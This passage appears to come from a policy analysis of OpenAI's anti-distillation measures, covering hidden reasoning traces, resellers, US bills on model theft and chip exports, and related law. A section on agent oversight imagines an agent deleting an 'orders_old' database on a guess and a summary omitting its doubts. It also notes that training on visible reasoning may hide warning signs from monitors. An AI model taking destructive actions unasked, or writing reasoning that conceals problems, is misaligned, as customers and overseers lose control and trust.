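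Anthropic also charges for some blocked requests, which 日本時事新聞 reports the company listed as a drawback. The charge falls mainly on copiers. If blocked requests are of average size, they account for less than 0.1% of honest customers' spending, whereas a copier with the 0.9% success rate from OpenAI's test would pay for about 110 failures for each trace obtained. An auditor who has one request in ten blocked would spend a larger share on blocked requests than the average honest customer, but Anthropic could refund the charge whenever a customer successfully disputes a block.

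### Resellers and researchers

Businesses that sell direct access to OpenAI's models now have to pass a review by OpenAI. The rule may burden honest intermediaries more than the grey-market ones it is aimed at, which already ignore OpenAI's restrictions. A small company can't serve its first customer until it has approval from OpenAI, which sells the same access directly.

The technical rules also affect intermediaries, some of which send each request to the cheapest model that can handle it. With GPT-6.2, moving a conversation to a less capable model loses the earlier reasoning. An intermediary can avoid this by keeping each conversation on one model, but its customers then save less money. Anthropic has similar limits, though the earlier reasoning becomes usable again when the conversation returns to the original model, as long as the software has kept that reasoning.

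OpenAI's usage policies are difficult for researchers who write or grade datasets with its models, because the rules depend on what a dataset is for. Suppose a university group has GPT-6.2 Astra write and mark questions for a public benchmark, and a company later trains a rival assistant on them. The group probably hasn't broken the rules, since it had no such purpose, but the university's lawyers may want more certainty. The group could publish the questions under a licence that forbids training rival models on them, but this would make the dataset less open. It could also use an open-weight model whose licence permits training, such as OpenAI's own gpt-oss-20b, and accept weaker questions or less accurate marks.

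*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* makes a related complaint about a different Anthropic safeguard, which limits help with "frontier LLM development". The post argues that no clear line separates such work from other AI research, including safety research, and that Anthropic's classifiers have tended to raise false alarms, so the limits will affect more work than the company intends. OpenAI would have the same problem if it tried to enforce its dataset rules with a classifier.

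Outside testers of OpenAI's defences are in a more awkward position, because the ban on bypassing safeguards to obtain protected reasoning applies whatever their purpose. Read literally, it would cover researchers like those who reported a weakness to OpenAI in August, unless they had an agreement with the company. OpenAI benefits from such reports, so it has good reason to give advance permission to anyone who tests on their own account and reports the results privately.

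Businesses that want their own small model are also losing an authorised way to get one. OpenAI has closed fine-tuning to new users, and existing users can continue training only for the coming months. The closure may have nothing to do with distillation, but a shop that might once have trained a small OpenAI model to sort its emails now has to use one without fine-tuning. At the standard price OpenAI announced for GPT-6 Luna in September, reading a million emails of 500 tokens each would cost only about $50.

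### Seeing when an agent goes wrong

O'Shei objects to hidden reasoning mainly because of its effect on customers who let agents work for hours without supervision. O'Shei accepts that a reasoning trace isn't always reliable, but argues that it often shows the first sign of an automated process going wrong. A customer who sees that sign may be able to stop the agent before it does something destructive. Customers also pay for the hidden text, including 32 cents for the 8,000 tokens of repeated reasoning in the example above.

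The November measures took less away from customers than this suggests, since OpenAI was already showing them summaries instead of traces. The measures mainly make it harder to get around that earlier decision. OpenAI argues that summaries show customers roughly how the model is approaching a task without revealing the exact text that made OpenAI's student model better at cyberattacks.

OpenAI also checks agents itself. According to its changelog, its monitoring of customers' GPT-6 Astra sessions can raise an alert or stop a conversation for review. Its monitors could use evidence that customers lack, because OpenAI holds the full reasoning traces. Keeping the traces private may also make them more informative, because if every customer read them, OpenAI would be under pressure to train the model to write presentable reasoning, which could hide warning signs.

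But OpenAI's monitoring can't replace the customer's own. The checks don't pause the agent, so it may already have deleted a file by the time an alert arrives. OpenAI is also looking for misaligned behaviour, whereas many damaging failures are ordinary mistakes that only the customer would recognise. Suppose an online shop's agent deletes a database called "orders_old" because the name suggests that nobody needs it. The shop's staff know that the database holds their tax records, but to OpenAI the deletion might look like sensible tidying.

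A summary might describe this step as "removing unused data" and leave out that the agent had guessed this from the name, which the full trace would show. The customer can't compare the summary with the trace, so if the summary mentions no doubts, they can't tell whether the model had none or the summary omitted them. An investigator trying to find exactly where the agent misread an instruction has the same problem.

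Customers can still control what the agent does. If their own software runs the tools, it can hold every deletion until a person approves it, without anyone reading the agent's reasoning. For agents that run on OpenAI's service, the company added an automatic review in October. A model approves or refuses certain tool requests, for an additional token charge. Customers can also tell the agent to state its assumptions as it works, and OpenAI's guide includes prompts for this. The agent writes these notes for the customer, though, and may leave out a guess that it has treated as fact.

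Requiring a person to approve a deletion before the tool runs is probably a better safeguard than showing the trace, because few people could read an agent's reasoning fast enough to intervene. Approval helps much less when an agent spends six hours on the wrong problem and each step looks harmless. O'Shei's objection is most persuasive in such cases. OpenAI could partly answer it by checking the hidden trace for behaviour that customers have asked to be warned about, such as the agent guessing what a database contains. Each alert would reveal very little of the reasoning, although OpenAI would have to limit how many checks a customer could request.

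## What does OpenAI ask of governments and other companies, and what do critics say?

OpenAI's November document ends with sections on national security and what other developers can do. It asks for closer coordination among AI developers, governments and deployment partners, according to Webindia123. Deployment partners are the cloud companies and other businesses through which customers access a model.

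### Two requests to the US government

日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI supports tighter export controls on chips and a law that would let the US government identify and sanction foreign actors who extract capabilities from models.

The sanctions request closely resembles the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, though neither 日本時事新聞 nor 新智元 reports that OpenAI endorsed it by name. Under the bill, the government would publish a list of those it held responsible for copying American models, and could use export controls and sanctions against them. 何 (2026), in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill without objection. Nearly three weeks earlier, 虎嗅网's *“对抗性蒸馏”成新风险，美国拟立法打击AI“薅羊毛”* (2026) reported that the whole House had passed it. 何's account is more likely to be correct, because it is later and more specific.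 In mid-November, Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging the government to pass the bill, arguing that it would give the United States time to develop its models safely.

Hansen also wants the government to put Chinese developers that distil American models on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that American companies need a licence to supply with controlled goods. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that, by October, the government had not listed any of them for distillation.

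A listing might do little to prevent copying. The Commerce Department listed Z.AI in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, but the company still released GLM-5.3, and its alleged copying of GPT-5.5 took place while it was on the list. A listing makes it harder for a company to buy chips, but doesn't stop it from buying accounts from a reseller. Sanctions against the resellers and the companies that process their payments would interfere with copying more directly.

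A milder bipartisan bill would have NIST, the US standards agency, write guidance on distillation attacks and would bring companies together on cyber defence (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). One sponsor told Johnson that staying ahead is "incredibly expensive" for American companies and that distillation rewards stealing over innovation. The guidance would probably help small developers most, since they can't afford a large investigations team.

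### The chip bills

新智元 reports that OpenAI supports the Chip Security Act, the MATCH Act and a third bill whose Chinese name means roughly "AI supervision act". The third is probably the AI OVERWATCH Act, which also concerns chip exports.

| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Require a way to check the location of export-controlled chips, and require sellers to report chips that turn up in the wrong place |
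| MATCH Act | Press allied countries to match American limits on selling chipmaking equipment to China |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Let Congress review and block sales of advanced AI chips to China, much as it can with arms exports |

The Chip Security Act targets smuggling. One proposed way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a signal from a server at a known place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A slow reply proves less, because network delays can also cause it.

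In April, Urwin described a bill from three senators, apparently the MATCH Act, that would keep adversaries from getting semiconductor technology through the United States or its partners. He pointed out that the bill would contradict President Trump's decision to allow trade in AI chips with China, so OpenAI is asking Congress for something the president may not want.

None of the three bills appears to have become law by early December. Congress could instead put similar rules into the annual defence bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of that bill by mid-October. In December, The Washington Sun reported that Congress was considering stricter chip controls in the bill and that lawmakers were seeking Trump's approval.

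Chip controls may seem to have little to do with copying. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a think tank's case for government action, connects the two by citing Anthropic's point that distillation on a large scale takes a lot of computing power. That is true of the whole project but not of the copying itself. The number of operations needed to train a model is roughly

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens. Moonshot's Kimi K2 uses 32 billion parameters per token, and Moonshot first trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Fine-tuning the same model on 10 billion copied tokens would take about 2 × 10²¹, less than a thousandth as many.

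Chip controls can hardly prevent that last step. They can make it harder to build a base model worth fine-tuning and to do the reinforcement learning afterwards, which raised scores in OpenAI's experiment more than the choice between traces and summaries did. But they would hinder a Chinese company that had never copied anything just as much, so they are a very poorly targeted remedy for distillation, though OpenAI may also want them for other reasons. CNAS treats distillation as only one of China's ways to catch up, alongside industrial espionage and several ways of getting more computing power, including smuggling chips and renting foreign hardware.

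### Advice to other developers

According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI advises other developers to check both answers and tool calls for leaked reasoning, save successful attacks and retry them after every update to their defences, and agree on enforcement standards with their partners.

A developer can start retesting old attacks immediately, with little effort. Checking tool calls takes more work because it requires a classifier. Neither helps the developer of an open-weight model much, because users can read the model's reasoning anyway.

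Rival developers could run into antitrust trouble if they coordinate enforcement, because agreeing on which customers to refuse can look like a boycott. A developer that requires its cloud partner to close fraudulent accounts within a day, by contrast, is only setting terms for a business that sells its product. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) discusses a proposed bill meant to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate cooperation on AI security.

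Such a bill would need to define legitimate cooperation narrowly. If OpenAI tells Anthropic which network addresses a fraudulent reseller uses, honest customers lose very little. But OpenAI's usage policies also forbid customers to build substitutes for its models. If the leading developers jointly agreed to enforce such rules, a start-up could be left without any leading model to help it build a competing one, even if it used its own name and paid full price. An exemption could cover fraud and attempts to extract protected reasoning, and leave each company to decide alone how to treat competitors.

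### What existing law covers

No American court appears to have decided whether distilling a commercial model through its API is unlawful. The clearest claim is breach of contract, since Toner told the Senate that the American companies themselves classed the campaigns that way. Customers accept OpenAI's terms, including the ban on building competitors, when they open an account.

Winning such a case could still be difficult. OpenAI would have to identify the person behind a false name, who may live in China, and show what the breach cost it. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed a case in which X, the social network, tried to use its terms to stop a company collecting public posts. The judge reasoned that X was trying to create a private form of copyright over material it didn't own. A distiller could argue the same about a model's answers, although these, unlike the posts, are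 available only to OpenAI's customers.

#### Copyright

Copyright is a doubtful defence against distillation because American law requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in March 2025 in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. An answer that a model writes by itself may therefore belong to nobody. OpenAI's standard terms have also long given customers whatever rights the company has in the output. Finally, copyright protects the wording of a text but not the method it describes, so a student model that learned the teacher's way of solving problems without repeating its sentences would probably not infringe.

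Even if copyright protected the outputs, a distiller could argue that training on them was fair use, the American exception that allows some copying without permission. In February 2025 a judge rejected that defence for Ross Intelligence, which had used the legal publisher Thomson Reuters' editorial notes to train a competing search tool. Ross appealed. In June 2025 another judge accepted the defence for Anthropic's training on books. A distiller building a rival assistant looks more like Ross than Anthropic, because it would also be copying from a direct competitor to replace its product.

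#### Trade secrets and computer misuse

Trade secret law applies much more easily to the hidden reasoning than to the visible answers. To qualify, information has to be valuable because others don't have it, and its owner has to take reasonable steps to keep it secret. Encryption, refusal training and the ban on extraction all count as reasonable steps, so OpenAI's technical defences also strengthen its legal position. The visible answers are harder to protect because OpenAI sells them to anyone who pays. But in *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a federal appeals court held that mass collection from an insurance database could be improper even though anybody could get a single quote. OpenAI might cite that ruling against somebody who had collected millions of answers.

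The owner also has to show that the other side acquired or used the secret improperly, and under the federal statute, reverse engineering alone isn't improper. A more practical problem, according to 虎嗅网, is the difficulty of proving a link between particular outputs and a rival model's abilities. OpenAI's records can show what an account received, but only the rival knows what went into its training set.

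The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, punishes access without authorisation. The Supreme Court ruled in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that people don't break it by misusing information they are entitled to see. A customer who trains a model on ordinary answers is in much the same position. OpenAI would have a stronger case against someone it had banned who came back under a false name, because an appeals court ruled in 2016 that a company broke this law by continuing to use Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop. The July campaign falls somewhere between the two. The operators had accounts and never broke the encryption, but they obtained text that OpenAI had deliberately kept from them. 虎嗅网 adds that suspects abroad are hard to prosecute.

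According to 何, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy concludes in a memorandum that hacking and trade secret laws are inadequate against copying on this scale. This helps explain OpenAI's interest in sanctions, which the government can impose without winning a lawsuit.

#### Sanctions for breaking a company's terms

Critics cited by 何 object that the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act relies too heavily on breaches of terms of service. Each company writes its own terms and can change them at any time. OpenAI changed its terms on 20 November to spell out that customers may not use its models to grade a substitute model's work. If federal sanctions depended on those terms, such a change could, without a vote in Congress, widen the group of people the government may punish.

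The critics would limit the offence to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction. This would cover an operator who collects reasoning traces through thousands of false accounts. It would exclude a programmer in Shanghai who uses a false account to fix code, and a university that trains a small model on published answers. It would also exclude a foreign company that copied a model through an account in its own name, a case OpenAI would surely want to include. But OpenAI could close that company's account, so the gap seems acceptable.

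### Do American developers hold others to a different standard?

Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, argues that Washington applies a double standard by calling it fair use when American developers train on the world's writing but a "malicious attack" when Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models.

This criticism dates back to the accusations against DeepSeek. *Distilling the arguments down* quotes a 404 Media headline from early 2025, "OpenAI Furious DeepSeek Might Have Stolen All the Data OpenAI Stole From Us". According to the essay, the backlash forced the American companies to back away from their public complaints for a time.

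Opening thousands of false accounts is deceptive in a way that reading public web pages isn't, but American developers haven't always obtained their data legitimately either. In the 2025 case about Anthropic's training on books, the judge ruled that training was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not, and Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion. Reddit has also sued Anthropic, alleging that it collected users' posts in breach of Reddit's terms, an allegation similar to the one Anthropic makes against DeepSeek.

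American companies also copy one another. Nathan Lambert's *The distillation panic* quotes a court exchange in which OpenAI's lawyer asked Elon Musk whether xAI had ever distilled OpenAI's technology, and Musk began by saying that AI companies generally do. The law OpenAI wants would apply only to foreign actors, so it wouldn't cover xAI.

The charge of double standards most weakens any claim that OpenAI owns what others have learned from its models, because a company can't easily argue that learning from a novel is fair but learning from a chatbot is theft. The charge weakens the complaint about false accounts less, and it doesn't affect the argument that copies may lack safeguards.

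### Lobbying and competition

In *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Stokel-Walker (2026) observes that the big American labs are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models erode their commercial edge. Stokel-Walker adds that who writes the rules may matter as much as what they contain.

The sanctions law OpenAI asks for would in principle affect only those who copy, but the chip controls it asks for would hold back every Chinese competitor, including those that don't copy, and might leave more chips for American buyers. The chip controls would therefore serve OpenAI's commercial interests well beyond what is needed to address distillation.

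Companies could also use sanctions against competitors if the evidence came mainly from those that stand to benefit. The critics in 何's article worry about this because the bill requires too little evidence before the government adds a name to its public list, and might let the government rely on AI companies' disclosures without independent checks. The July campaign illustrates the risk. OpenAI named people connected with Moonshot but, as Johnson noted, gave no hard evidence. Under a weak rule, that accusation might have been enough for a listing.

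The critics propose that the government publish a summary of the evidence for each accusation. A summary as detailed as Anthropic's February account would let the accused company answer a specific claim. OpenAI will soon have a chance to provide similar detail, since 日本時事新聞 reports that it has promised to describe another operation it recently disrupted.

Some people who don't sell AI models also support government action. IAPS argues that companies' defences are necessary but insufficient, partly because copied models could have military uses. Maldonado, in *The United States Needs a Strategic Response to Adversarial AI Distillation*, says policymakers are right to take the threat seriously. Their support makes it harder to dismiss the whole issue as lobbying, though it doesn't justify every measure OpenAI has linked to the issue.

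Urwin raises a different worry about competition. He expects that alliances could increasingly replace broad releases of new models, with a few companies sharing resources and protecting their products at everyone else's expense.

### How much of China's progress comes from distillation?

The NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement", and say that it makes development significantly faster and cheaper. Others consider it one of several causes of the companies' progress. This matters for policy because how much better defences at OpenAI and Anthropic could slow China down depends on how much of that progress comes from copying. If copying explains little of it, even perfect defences might not have much effect.

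As a rough first indication, the amount of copied text makes distillation look negligible. DeepSeek has reported training its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens. Anthropic attributed about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, and even at a generous 10,000 tokens each, these would contain 1.5 billion tokens, or 0.01% of V3's training total.

But the comparison is misleading, because only the first stage of training uses enormous quantities of ordinary text. The later stages use far less material, of much higher quality. DeepSeek has said that it fine-tuned R1 on about 800,000 examples. 150,000 exchanges is nearly a fifth of that, enough to affect how a model reasons if the examples are good. MiniMax's more than 13 million exchanges could have a much larger effect. Anthropic did not say that the exchanges were used to train V3 or R1, so this is only a comparison of size.

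Experimental results are also mixed. Full traces helped Anthropic's student model repair software, but CTGT's student model learned financial reasoning equally well without a teacher. How much distillation contributes probably depends on the task. A model can practise school mathematics alone, because a program can check the answers, but it may need good examples before it can make any progress on a large software project. If so, distillation would help most when a developer starts on a new kind of work, and less once the developer has its own tests and enough computing power.

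In *The distillation panic*, Lambert calls distillation an industry standard. If most companies use it, distillation can't easily explain why one does better than another. Nvidia has also learned from Chinese open-weight models, so the learning goes both ways. Chinese developers have made their own advances too. DeepSeek published methods that reduce the memory a model needs for long texts and the computing resources needed for reinforcement learning, and developers elsewhere have adopted them.

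This evidence suggests that distillation has saved the Chinese companies time and money, perhaps a lot in programming, but that most of them would have built capable models without it. The agencies' word "core" is stronger than the public evidence supports, although the agencies may have seen training records that outsiders have not.

The next Chinese models should provide better evidence of how much stolen traces matter. If OpenAI's and Anthropic's defences hold, models trained from now on will be trained on far fewer of these traces than last summer's models were. A clear slowdown in programming and cyber skills, but not in mathematics, would suggest that the traces had been important. But if Congress tightens chip controls at the same time, researchers will find it much harder to tell whether the defences or the controls caused a slowdown.
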